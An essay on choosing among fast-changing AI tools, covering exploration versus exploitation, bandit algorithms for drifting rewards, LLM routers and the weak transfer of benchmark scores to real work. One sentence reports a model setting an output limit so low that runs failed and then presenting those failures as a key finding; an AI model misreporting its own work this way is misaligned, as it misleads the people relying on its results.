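# When to switch and when to commit as AI tools keep changing

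## Choosing among AI tools that keep changing

People and firms that use artificial intelligence at work choose among chat assistants, coding agents that write and run software, and the underlying models, which developers rent by the amount of text they process. Suppliers replace these products every few months, and the best tool for a job in spring may rank third by autumn, so users face the choice repeatedly. In each period, such as a week or a budget quarter, a user works with some tool and may also test another, move work over to it, or wait to learn more. Testing takes hours away from the work itself, and moving costs money and requires rework. Users who never look at other tools can lose out too, by missing a better one, but that loss is harder to see. Whether committing to one tool is better than constantly switching depends on several quantities that people seldom separate.

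### Exploration and exploitation

The usual terms for this tension, exploration and exploitation, come from organization theory. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, used exploration to cover search, experimentation, risk taking and discovery, and exploitation to cover refinement, efficiency, selection and execution. A software team explores when it spends one day a month trying a new coding agent, and exploits when it improves its instructions and automatic tests for the agent it already has. Both activities draw on the same limited hours. An organization that only explores spends time and effort on experiments but gets little out of them because it never becomes good at anything, while one that only exploits can get stuck with an inferior option.

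March also argued that ordinary learning from experience favours exploitation over exploration, because the benefits of exploitation come sooner, are more certain and are closer to the people doing the work. People get more from a familiar activity as they become better at it, so skill at an inferior activity can keep them from taking up a superior one. An analyst with two years' practice on one assistant will probably get better work from it than from a stronger rival on the first afternoon, and may wrongly conclude that the rival is worse.

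A simulation in the same paper gives a less obvious reason to keep some variety. March modelled an organization of 50 members with a shared code of beliefs about a reality with 30 features. Members learned from the code, and the code shifted toward the beliefs of members who were more accurate than it was. Over 80 runs, knowledge ended up highest when the code changed quickly and members were slow to adopt it, because the slow adopters kept different beliefs available for the code to draw on. Reality did not change during these runs, so the result does not depend on a changing environment. By analogy, a firm that moves every employee to the approved tool in the first week has nobody left using other tools who could show that the approved one was a poor choice.

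### The terms of the decision

Each option in a decision about when to switch is called an "arm", after the one-armed bandit, an old name for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines learns what each one pays only by playing it.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | One option in a repeated choice, here usually one AI tool, whose payoff the user learns by using it | One of three coding agents on a developer's laptop |
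| Reward drift | Change over time in what an option pays, so that old experience of it misleads | An assistant that garbled spreadsheets in March handles them well in September |
| Gap (*g*) | How much more the best tool yields per period than the tool in comparison | The best transcription tool saves an office two hours a week more than its present one |
| Reversal rate (*h*) | The chance per period that the better of two tools becomes the worse | Two contract-review tools trade places about once in ten weeks, so *h* is about 0.1 a week |
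| Regret | The payoff lost by a way of choosing, compared with a stated benchmark | A translator who alternated between two tools all year ended 30 hours behind steady use of the better one |
| Switching cost (*c*) | What an actor loses each time it changes tools, including money, rework and a temporary fall in output | A team spends 15 hours rewriting its instructions and checks for a new agent |
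| Commitment | A choice that is costly to undo, made for what it yields or for its effect on others | A firm signs a two-year licence and builds its help desk on one supplier's model |

A regret figure means little without a stated benchmark. The translator who lost 30 hours compared with using the better single tool throughout might have lost 50 compared with picking the right tool every week.

Three of the quantities give a rough test for switching. If the better tool yields *g* more per period, and the chance of a reversal is *h* per period, the lead lasts 1/*h* periods on average. Switching then gains about *g*/*h* before the first reversal, and is worthwhile if that exceeds *c*. If the gap is two hours a week and the reversal rate is 0.1 a week, the expected gain is 20 hours, which justifies a switch that takes 15 hours but not one that takes 30. Doubling the reversal rate reduces the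 expected gain exactly as much as halving the gap. The test leaves out what happens after the reversal and the skill a user builds up by staying. It also assumes that the user knows *g* and *h*, though finding them out is a large part of the difficulty.

### Four kinds of change

Talk of fast-moving AI conflates four different events: all tools may improve together, the ranking may reverse, prices may fall, or a supplier may withdraw a tool or restrict who can use it. These events affect *g*, *h* and *c* differently, and much of what seems to justify switching does not.

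Common improvement is the best documented kind. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmark tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, the group found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out. The trend for models without that ability was 6 points a year.

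If every tool gains the same amount, the gap between any two stays the same and nobody has a new reason to switch. But when tools improve by the same proportion, the gap grows. If two tools save 10 and 12 hours a week and both double in value, the gap goes from two hours to four, and a switch that wasn't worthwhile last year may be worthwhile now. Users benefit from the general improvement only if their own tool improves. A firm that built its system on a 2024 model and never updated it falls behind all the rivals whose tools have improved.

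Reversals, in which one company overtakes another, are the most direct reason to switch, but they happen less often than the headline figures suggest. In an analysis from July 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times. For someone deciding whether to change supplier, the more useful count is how often the leading company changed. Epoch AI's September data list 13 record-setting reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In seven of the 12 successions, one OpenAI model replaced another, so the leading company changed only five times in 21 months, or about once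 every four months. Globaia, a website that charts the same index over a longer span, counts 12 changes of laboratory between GPT-4 and late 2026, a similar pace.

The leader changes every few weeks if each arm is a model, but only a few times a year if each arm is a supplier. An OpenAI customer could have used most of the new leading models without changing supplier, though not always at the same price.

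Some changes in which company led were also short-lived. Google took the lead in March 2025 and again in November 2025, but OpenAI took it back after 16 days the first time and 23 days the second. A firm that moved its work to Google each time would barely have finished moving before OpenAI led again. At the five changes of company, the new leader was only 0.8 to 2.8 points ahead of the old one, which is three to ten weeks of progress at the usual rate of 14 points a year.

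Part of the movement in model rankings is measurement error. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. In the data behind Epoch AI's July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again by 0.3 points, and by the September update Fable 5 led by 0.8. Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds models and tests, and the uncertainty interval around each of the two September scores is about six points wide. A buyer who switched with each update would have been reacting to differences too small to distinguish from measurement error.

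The two companies have kept overtaking each other. Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record index score of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and within days OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Epoch then tried both on tasks from its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that neither met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The full report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, scored GPT-6.2 Astra 17 points below Fable on those tasks, even though their index scores were nearly the same. The *g* in the switching test should therefore be the gap on the user's own tasks, and a public ranking is weak evidence of that gap.

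Prices have fallen faster than scores have risen. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model of January 2025, and 0.04 cents with another OpenAI model less than 18 months later. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter two years later. These figures are based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*).

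The exact rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay. Benchmark prices also exclude the wages of the person who checks the answer, which are not falling at the same 13-fold annual rate.

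Martindale (2026) concludes in *The price of AI is crashing* that vendor loyalty and subscriptions have limited appeal when prices fall this fast. That seems right as advice about long fixed-price contracts, since a customer who locks in a price per question for a year could be paying around 13 times the going rate by the last week. It is a much weaker argument for changing tools, because if the current supplier cuts its prices along with everyone else, the price gap between it and its competitors stays the same.

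Falling prices can even weaken the case for switching on price. At 30 cents a question, 10,000 questions cost $3,000, and a rival at half the price saves $1,500. At four hundredths of a cent the same work costs $4 and the rival saves $2, which repays nobody's afternoon of rework. (Heavy users of agents, whose consumption grows as prices drop, may still have large bills.)

Differences in price change how models rank. On October 23, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese model cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 to Opus's 58 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. Three other leading models scored 53. Which of the five is best depends on whether Opus's three-point lead over Kimi improves results on the job at hand.

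When a supplier retires a model, its users have to switch whatever the gap, and they incur *c* on a date they did not choose. When a supplier restricts a model, firms without access cannot switch to it at any cost. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that selected partners were using it to find and fix bugs before its public release. The model added nothing to *g* for firms outside that group, however good it was.

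Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, offer some protection against withdrawal, because a supplier cannot take back a file that a firm already has. However, they lag behind the best closed models in capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. A user who can accept last summer's best performance can therefore get a good deal of protection by choosing an open-weight model.

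### Three theories

In the textbook version of the search problem, one actor chooses among a few options with unknown but stable payoffs. March listed the complications: new options appear, payoffs shift, and payoffs may depend on what other people choose. Bandit theory covers the first two for a single learner. Its rules for how often to test, which include algorithms for drifting rewards, are evaluated by their regret. The basic form assumes that switching is free and the learner has no competitors.

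Organizational ecologists study whole populations of firms. They start from the observation that organizations often change more slowly than their surroundings (structural inertia). A market may therefore adapt because some firms fail and others replace them, even if each firm learns little. On this view, a firm that commits to a tool is partly betting on which environment will last.

Evolutionary game theory models situations in which the value of a choice depends on what others choose. A tool may be more useful because clients and colleagues use it too. Strategies that do better than average spread, which changes how well every strategy does. A mediocre tool can therefore be the right choice if enough clients and colleagues use it, and committing early can be worthwhile if it leads others to adopt the same tool.

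The theory that fits depends on who is choosing. A freelance transcriber picking an app has something close to a pure bandit problem. For a software firm whose clients insist on one supplier's platform, the platform those clients choose next may matter more than any benchmark.

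## Learning which tool is best when the answer goes out of date

In the simplest bandit problem, the odds never change, so what a gambler learns about a slot machine stays true. Most rules for changing payoffs are modified versions of rules for this stable case, so it helps to see how one of those original rules works and where it fails.

### A rule for a stable world

The best known rule, UCB-1 (for "upper confidence bound"), gives every option a score and picks the option with the highest one. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, write the score in a form that, for results between 0 and 1, comes to

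score = *m* + √(*ξ* · ln *t* / *n*)

where *m* is the option's average result so far, *n* is how often the user has tried it, *t* is the number of choices made so far, and *ξ* is a constant, ½ in their simulations. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for an option that the user has hardly tried, and it shrinks with use. Because ln *t* keeps growing slowly, even a poor option gets another turn now and then.

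Suppose an accounting office sends invoices one at a time to either of two extraction tools, and counts a job as a success if nobody has to correct the result. Tool A succeeds on 80% of jobs and tool B on 60%. If the office follows UCB-1, and we ignore random variation in the results, about 50 of the first 1,000 jobs go to B, which is a small share to use for checking. Then an update by A's supplier cuts its success rate to 40%. About 610 of the next 1,000 jobs still go to A, because its 950 old results keep its average high. At job 2,000 that average is still 64%, above B's 60%.

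The delay depends on which tool changes. If B had improved to 90% instead, UCB-1 would have switched to it soon after its next test of B, because it had only 50 old results to outweigh. Garivier and Moulines found the same difference in a simulation of 10,000 rounds. One option succeeded 40% of the time, rose to 90% at round 3,000 and fell back at round 5,000, while the best of the others stayed at 50%. UCB-1 switched to the improved option very quickly, then took a very long time to leave it after it got worse. Someone who judges tools by their lifetime record will be slowest to give up an old favourite that has got worse.

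They also proved that any rule that is very efficient when nothing changes must sometimes be slow to notice a change. In a stable world, UCB-1's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds *T*, because it rarely tests losing arms. But this always leaves some long stretch without a test, in which a losing arm could become the best one unnoticed. When that happens, the regret of such a rule can reach the order of *T*/ln *T*, nearly proportional to time. No rule can guarantee regret below the order of √*T* in both stable and changing worlds.

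The Gittins index exactly solves a related problem in which the tools don't change and early rewards count for more than late ones. A tool's index is the fixed payment per period that would leave the user indifferent between taking the payment permanently and continuing to use the tool for as long as that seems worthwhile. An untested tool can have a higher index than a familiar one with the same expected result, since the user can drop it if it disappoints. Always using the tool with the highest index is optimal, and each index depends only on that tool's own history, so ten tools need only ten separate calculations.

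*Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (Guha, Munagala and Shi, 2007) explains that this setting assumes arms don't change while nobody plays them. AI tools often violate that assumption, because a supplier's update changes the product for people who have stopped using it as much as for its daily users.

### Forgetting on purpose

The obvious repair is to give old results less weight. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past result by a factor *γ*, slightly below 1, each round. A result from *k* rounds ago then has weight *γ*^*k*, and the score becomes

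score = *m*(*γ*) + 2√(*ξ* · ln *N*(*γ*) / *n*(*γ*))

Here *m*(*γ*) is the weighted average of the tool's results, *n*(*γ*) is the sum of their weights, and *N*(*γ*) is the sum of the weights for all tools. When the user neglects a tool, *n*(*γ*) decays and the bonus rises, so the user eventually tests the tool again. Garivier and Moulines used *γ* = 0.9975 in their 10,000-round simulation, so a result from 400 rounds ago had 37% of its original weight.

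Their own proposal, sliding-window UCB, is blunter. It gives full weight to the last *τ* rounds and none to anything earlier:

score = *m*(*τ*) + √(*ξ* · ln min(*t*, *τ*) / *n*(*τ*))

where *m*(*τ*) and *n*(*τ*) are the tool's average and number of trials within the window. For the accounting office, a window of 200 jobs changes the count of jobs that go to the worse tool roughly as follows.

| Rule | First 1,000 jobs | Next 1,000 if A falls to 40% | Next 1,000 if A stays at 80% |
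|---|---|---|---|
| UCB-1 | 50 | 610 | 13 |
| Window of 200 jobs | 125 | 150 | 125 |

The windowed rule never stops testing, because it keeps discarding the results of earlier tests. Each job given to the worse tool yields 0.2 fewer correct invoices on average. Over 2,000 jobs, using the window means about 37 more corrections if nothing changes, but about 77 fewer if A collapses halfway. The office should prefer the windowed rule if it thinks the chance of such a collapse is above roughly one in three.

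How long should the window be? Garivier and Moulines bound the expected number of wrong choices by, in essence, the sum of two terms:

*C* · *T* · ln *τ* / *τ* + *τ* · *Υ*

*Υ* (upsilon) is the number of abrupt changes in *T* rounds, and *C* is larger when the gap between tools is small. The left-hand term is the loss from repeated testing, which falls as the window gets longer. The right-hand term is the loss from stale data, because the rule may lead to bad choices for up to a full window after each change. Setting *τ* = 2√(*T* · ln *T* / *Υ*) roughly balances the two. With one change in 2,000 jobs, that gives a window of about 250 jobs, and four times as many changes would halve it.

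*A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) reports that the two forgetting rules performed about equally well in simulation, with the sliding window slightly ahead, and that both did far better than plain UCB-1 on the changing problems. Garivier and Moulines also tested two arms whose ranking alternated in smooth cycles. Both forgetting rules tracked the cycles, but UCB-1 failed to identify the better arm.

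When changes keep coming at a steady rate of *r* per job, the suggested window is 2√(−ln *r* / *r*). If reversals are the only changes and happen at a rate of 0.1 a week, as in the contract-review example, a team with 50 jobs a week has *r* = 0.002 and a window of about 110 jobs, or a little over two weeks. The average lead lasts ten weeks, so the team has most of it left to use what it learned. A person with one substantial job a week has *r* = 0.1, which is high for a formula meant for small rates, and a window of almost ten weeks. By the time this person has enough results to judge, the lead is on average over. The team does better because it gets 50 times as many observations between reversals.

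### What drift costs

Abrupt breakpoints poorly describe products that change a little with every update. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) measures the total amount of change instead of the number of changes. This total is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in any arm's expected payoff, and it may not exceed a limit *V*, the variation budget. A tool whose success rate climbs from 60% to 70% and falls back adds 0.2 to the sum, whether it moves in two jumps or a hundred steps.

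For *K* arms and *T* rounds, they proved that the best regret anyone can guarantee is of the order

(*K* · *V*)^(1/3) · *T*^(2/3)

apart from a small factor that depends on the number of arms. The benchmark here is demanding: an oracle that picks the best arm afresh in every round. In the stable case the corresponding rate is √*T*, or ln *T* if one arm is clearly better than the rest.

Dividing by *T* gives the average loss per round. If the payoffs drift by *v* = *V*/*T* per round, this loss is of the order of the cube root of *K* · *v*. If drift continues at a constant rate, the loss never fades, however long the user keeps learning. Because of the cube root, halving the drift reduces the loss by only about a fifth, as does cutting the number of candidate tools from eight to four. Halving the loss takes an eightfold reduction in drift.

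The proof uses a hard case in which time is divided into batches. In each batch, one randomly chosen arm is better than the others, but by too little to identify it reliably before the batch ends. In this sense, many small changes are harder to handle than a few large ones. With a fixed number of abrupt changes, the achievable regret is of order √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors.

To show that the rate is achievable, Besbes and colleagues took Exp3, which picks arms at random but favors those that have done well, and restarted it from scratch at fixed intervals. For two arms, 5,000 rounds and a variation budget of 3, their formula gives a restart about every 157 rounds. In simulations with a fixed budget, regret grew as *T* to the power 0.70, close to the predicted two thirds. The prediction was less accurate when the budget grew as the square root of *T*, with regret growing as *T* to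 the power 0.92 instead of 0.83.

For AI tools, the variation budget overstates the problem in one way, because it counts improvement that all the tools share. If every tool gets better by the same amount, *V* goes up even though the best choice stays the same. But shared improvement misleads anyone who compares results from different dates. Suppose two tools' scores both rise from 60% to 70% between spring and autumn. A user who last tried the rival in spring will compare its old 60% with the familiar tool's current 70% and wrongly conclude that the familiar tool is better. Testing both on the same jobs in the same week removes this error more simply than any formula for weighting old results.

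When tools change faster, what you learn from a test also goes out of date sooner, so faster change doesn't necessarily call for more testing. In Posen and Levinthal's simulations of organizations, rapid change can be a reason to explore less.

### Tools that change while nobody is using them

In 1988 the statistician Peter Whittle proposed the restless bandit, which drops the assumption that arms stay frozen when nobody plays them. Each arm moves among a set of states with known probabilities that depend on whether someone is playing it.

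Guha and colleagues study a simple version in which each arm is either good and gives a reward, or bad and gives none. The player sees an arm's state only by playing it. Suppose a bad tool has a 10% chance of becoming good each week, and a good tool has the same chance of becoming bad. If the tool was bad when the user last tried it, the chance that it is good *k* weeks later is ½(1 − 0.8^*k*). That is 10% after one week, 30% after four and 45% after ten. So a user's judgment of a tool becomes less reliable over time, even if they have seen no new evidence.

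The best schedule of visits is hard to find when arms are restless. With frozen arms, each arm has its own index and the problem splits into separate pieces. With restless arms, the user's knowledge of all the other tools gets older during every week spent on one, so a good plan has to consider them together. Ten tools with 20 possible states each have about ten trillion joint states. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Even telling whether the best plan earns anything at all is that hard, which rules out an efficient general method for getting close to the optimum. The problem remains this hard even if no transition is random.

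Whittle got around this by requiring the player to use one arm per period on average, rather than exactly one in each period. Each arm can then be analyzed separately again and given a Whittle index, which generalizes the Gittins index. Practitioners use the index widely and it tends to perform well, but its guarantees are weak, and Guha and colleagues constructed a problem in which it does far worse than the best policy. For their own good-or-bad version, they found an efficient rule that always earns at least nearly half of the best possible reward.

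They also point out that with *n* such arms, a player who may switch can earn on the order of *n* times as much as one who sticks to the best single arm, because when one arm turns bad, another may be in a good spell. A gain that large requires spells that are long and independent of one another, and switching that takes no time or effort. If all tools improve together and moving to a new one takes two weeks, little of the gain remains.

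### Routers that choose among language models

Bandit rules fit best where software does the choosing, as in a router, a program that passes each request to one of several language models. A router makes thousands of choices, loses almost nothing by switching models, and can record how each choice turned out.

*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) routes requests among models using a discounted UCB rule with *γ* = 0.997, so a result loses about 95% of its weight over the next 1,000 requests. The router scores each model by estimating how well it will do from features of the request, adding a bonus for uncertainty and subtracting a penalty for cost. A "budget pacer" raises the penalty whenever recent spending exceeds the operator's ceiling. In the tests, the router chose among Llama-3.1-8B, at about $0.00003 a request, Mistral-Large, at $0.0005, and Gemini-2.5-Pro, at $0.015. The 1,824 test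 questions came from nine public benchmarks, and another language model graded the answers in advance on a scale from 0 to 1.

One experiment simulated an unannounced decline in quality. After 608 requests, Mistral's grades dropped by about 18% with no change in price, and after another 608 they recovered. Under a moderate budget, the router cut Mistral's share of requests from 71% to 50% while its grades were low. After the recovery, its share rose only to 54%, and average quality returned to 97.5% of its original level. The router detected the decline from its own results alone, but 608 requests were too few for it to restore Mistral's earlier share.

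In an experiment with changing prices, forgetting led to overspending when the bandit had no budget pacer. Gemini became almost free for the middle third of the run, and under a tight budget the router used this to raise its average grade by 0.071. In the stable first phase, a bandit with an infinite memory and a fixed cost penalty spent 1.07 times the tight ceiling. A bandit that forgot but had no pacer spent 2.62 times the ceiling in that phase, and 5.5 times after the old prices returned. Forgetting makes the estimates for rarely used models uncertain again, and the bonus for uncertainty then sends paid work to the expensive ones. With the pacer, spending never exceeded the ceiling by more than about 4%.

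Adding a new model took few requests. The router sent 20 requests to Gemini-2.5-Flash unconditionally, then used the scores to decide whether to keep using it. When the model was good and cheap, the router adopted it within about 142 requests in all 80 runs, though it ended up with only 4% to 10% of the traffic. When the model was bad, the router rejected it in every run. A busy service handles 142 requests in minutes, but a person who makes ten a day needs about two weeks.

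Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, keep testing unused models by running a random share *ρ* of requests on every model, as a shadow audit. Their router learns only from audits in a recent window of *W* requests. The sampling error in its estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*ρ* · *W*), but drift within the window adds further error. More audits therefore allow a shorter window. The returns diminish quickly, since halving the part of their regret bound due to drift takes eight times as many audits. Because audits score all models on the same requests at the same time, they also avoid the error of comparing one model's spring results with another's autumn results.

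Their simulation had 4,800 requests and four models, and the models' quality and the mix of tasks both changed twice. Forgetting old requests did not help. A router that learned only from the latest 700 requests earned 97.6% of what a router with perfect knowledge of current quality earned, and so did one that kept its whole history. A router that learned only during the first 400 requests still earned 96.9%. One likely reason is that the most expensive model stayed comparatively stable while the others changed. All the routers also used each request's features to choose a model, and much of what they learned seems to have remained useful after the changes.

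Both systems were tested on artificial changes in simulated traffic, so neither result shows how much drift-aware routing would gain on a live service. Taberner-Miller's tests at least used real models' answers. They are good evidence for watching quality and cost continuously, but weaker evidence for any particular rate of forgetting.

### Benchmarks as a substitute for one's own trials

A bandit learner sees only the payoff of the arm it plays, but people who buy AI tools can look up scores for tools they have never used. If those scores predicted results on the buyer's own work, buyers would hardly need to explore. Restless arms would also matter much less, because someone else would be tracking them. A firm could keep its current tool, check the rankings once a month, and switch when the gap justified it.

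Benchmark scores transfer poorly to real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong found that the two models had nearly equal index scores but finished 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own tasks. Each task score is the percentage of points earned on a checklist that Epoch would apply to a human employee's work, and 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over. In an earlier round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported scores of 65% for both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored about five points higher than its predecessor on the index but again scored 65% on the tasks, while Fable 5.2 reached 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, similar improvements in public scores came with a large gain in useful work for one supplier and none for the other.

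Hong and colleagues give several reasons for the mismatch. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Real work also requires judgment that tests with fixed answers don't measure. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test.

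An overall score can also hide differences between kinds of work. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee, Epoch AI) splits the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A software team that switched to GPT-6 Astra because of its overall score would have moved to the weaker model for its work, if differences of two or three points are meaningful.

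A more realistic benchmark may not settle which tool is best for a particular job. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results from one such benchmark, which has 206 tasks from 11 fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, the opposite of the order on Epoch's tasks. If each task counted equally, that lead would amount to about six tasks. Both rankings may well be right for the tasks tested, but neither shows which tool would read an accounting office's invoices better.

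So public scores are best used as a starting estimate that the user's own results gradually replace. Taberner-Miller's router starts with the weight of 1,164 earlier results for each model, and the forgetting factor reduces that weight as new results arrive. An office buying a tool can make a similar calculation. Suppose a benchmark predicts the tool's success rate on the office's jobs with a typical error of ten percentage points. If the true rate is near 70%, 21 jobs give an estimate with the same typical error, and from then on the office's own data deserve more weight than the benchmark.

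Telling two tools apart takes longer. At success rates near 70%, it takes about 60 jobs on each tool to distinguish a 17-point gap from chance at two standard errors. A three-point gap takes nearly 1,900 jobs on each, or somewhat fewer if both tools get the same jobs. A three-point lead that lasts for 500 jobs is worth at most 15 extra successes, and it ends long before the office could confirm it.

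Unlike routers, people have to put effort into switching tools, and they get better at a tool with practice. The bandit rules here leave out both factors, each of which makes it even less worthwhile to switch to a tool that is only slightly better.

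## How much to explore when change is fast

The usual advice for a time of rapid change is to try more new things. It rests on a chain of reasoning:

1. The ranking of tools has changed, so what users learned about them earlier is worth less.
2. Users whose knowledge is worth less give up less when they spend an hour on testing instead of working with their favourite.
3. Testing produces new knowledge to replace the old.
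4. So the faster tools change, the more time users should spend on testing.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third is true but leaves out how long the new knowledge will last. A week of testing is worth far more than the time it takes if the ranking changed once and will now hold for years, but it gives only a month of better choices if the ranking will change again next month.

Posen and Levinthal (2012) base their reply on this gap in *Chasing a Moving Target*. Recurring change makes old knowledge stale, but it also shortens the useful life of whatever an organization learns next. The first effect favours exploration and the second discourages it, so whether change calls for more exploration depends on which effect is larger. They mention an earlier result by the economists Keller and Rady, in which a monopolist whose demand curve shifts between two states may experiment less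 when the shifts become more frequent.

### What one check is worth

A small calculation shows both effects. Suppose a user compared two tools 13 weeks ago, has since used the one that did better, and can now compare them once more, free of charge. Each week there is a probability *h* that the worse tool becomes the better one, and the better tool yields *g* more per week.

The chance that the ranking is now the other way round is (1 − (1 − 2*h*)^13)/2. It never exceeds one half, because a second reversal undoes the first. If the ranking has reversed, the user switches and gains *g* in the first week. The expected advantage then shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*h* each week, since the tools may trade places again, and the user also values each week at 99% of the one before. Adding up all future weeks and multiplying by the chance of a reversal gives

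value of the check = *g* × [(1 − (1 − 2*h*)^13)/2] / [1 − 0.99(1 − 2*h*)]

| Reversal rate *h* per week | Chance that the ranking has reversed | Gain from switching if it has | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.3% | 83.5*g* | 1.1*g* |
| 0.01 | 11.5% | 33.6*g* | 3.9*g* |
| 0.05 | 37.3% | 9.2*g* | 3.4*g* |
| 0.2 | 49.9% | 2.5*g* | 1.2*g* |

When tools rarely swap ranks, a check almost always confirms what the user already knew. If they swap every few weeks, a check often reveals a change, but that information soon goes out of date. A check is worth the most, about 4.2*g*, when *h* is near 0.02, or roughly one reversal a year.

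A longer wait makes a check more valuable only if change is slow. Waiting 26 weeks instead of 13 nearly doubles the check's value at *h* = 0.001 and makes no difference at *h* = 0.2.

The rise and fall also appears when the user can check repeatedly, provided that checks take time. Suppose each check takes four hours, the gap between the tools is two hours a week, and switching takes no time. Ignoring discounting, the best interval between checks is about 66 weeks at a reversal rate of *h* = 0.001, 23 weeks at 0.01 and 13 weeks at 0.05. Above *h* = 0.125, no schedule saves more time than it takes, and the user does best to pick a tool and stay with it. If a check took less than an hour, though, even weekly checks would save more time than they took at any reversal rate. This is why a router, which can test a model in almost no time, can keep exploring when change is too fast for checks by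 a person to be worthwhile.

### Ten arms and a stream of shocks

Posen and Levinthal looked for the balance by simulating 25,000 firms, each choosing among ten arms for 500 periods. Each arm had its own chance of success, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22. A success earned one unit and a failure lost one. A firm's belief about an arm, *q*, started at 0.5 and then followed the average of all the firm's results from that arm.

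Firms chose by the softmax rule, which picks each arm with a probability proportional to

exp(10 · *q* / *τ*)

The higher the parameter *τ* (tau) is, the more a firm explores. A firm that rates three arms at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7 picks the 0.8 arm 96% of the time if *τ* is 0.25, 79% if it is 0.5 and 58% if it is 1. As *τ* approaches zero, the firm becomes "greedy" and always picks the arm it rates highest.

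In a stable world, firms with *τ* = 0.5 did best. They gained 280 units on average, which means 78% of their choices succeeded. Firms with *τ* = 1 ended up with more accurate beliefs, but they changed arms about every other period and so made little use of what they knew.

Posen and Levinthal then added shocks and varied their frequency from 0 to 32% of periods. After a shock, each arm had a 50% chance of getting a new success rate from the same distribution. The best *τ* was 0.56 without shocks. As shocks became more frequent, it rose while they were still very rare, then fell over most of the range. March had also tried a changing environment and found that exploration helped, but Posen and Levinthal point out that he tested only one rate of change, 2% per period. At that rate, their simulation gave the same result.

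To see why the best *τ* falls, they compared what firms knew at period 500 with what the same firms would have known if they had stopped updating their beliefs at period 400. At shock rates up to 1%, faster change destroyed more old knowledge, but firms also gained more from learning, so extra exploration was worthwhile. Above 2%, the gain from learning levelled off and then declined. At very high rates, *τ* hardly mattered, because no firm could learn much.

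### A bias towards action

Shocks also made firms switch more when their *τ* stayed the same. If an arm that a firm likes gets worse, repeated failures lower that arm's rating. A neglected arm may have improved, and its rating rises if the firm happens to try it. Both changes bring the ratings closer together. With *τ* at 0.5, the variance of a firm's beliefs was nearly a third lower when shocks hit 8% of periods than in a stable world.

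Under softmax, a firm switches more often when it rates its options more closely. At *τ* = 0.5, a firm that rates two arms at 0.80 and 0.70 chooses the first about seven times as often as the second. If the ratings are 0.75 and 0.72, the ratio falls below two to one. Posen and Levinthal call this an action bias. It can make firms switch more just when switching is less beneficial, even though no one has decided that exploration has become more valuable. A team that thinks four coding agents are about equally good may try a different one every month simply because its ratings are so close.

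Firms can also be biased towards exploring too little. In another experiment, with shocks in 5% of periods, Posen and Levinthal let the arms get better or worse on average over time. When the arms improved, firms saw better results from their favourite and took them as proof of its quality, while their ratings of neglected arms stayed at the old, lower level. This made them explore too little, so the best *τ* was higher.

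AI tools are closest to this last case, since the best documented change among them is that they all improve. Someone whose assistant has got much better over the year may take that as evidence that they chose well, even if every rival improved as much. Based on the simulation, such a user should explore more than the runs with neutral shocks would suggest.

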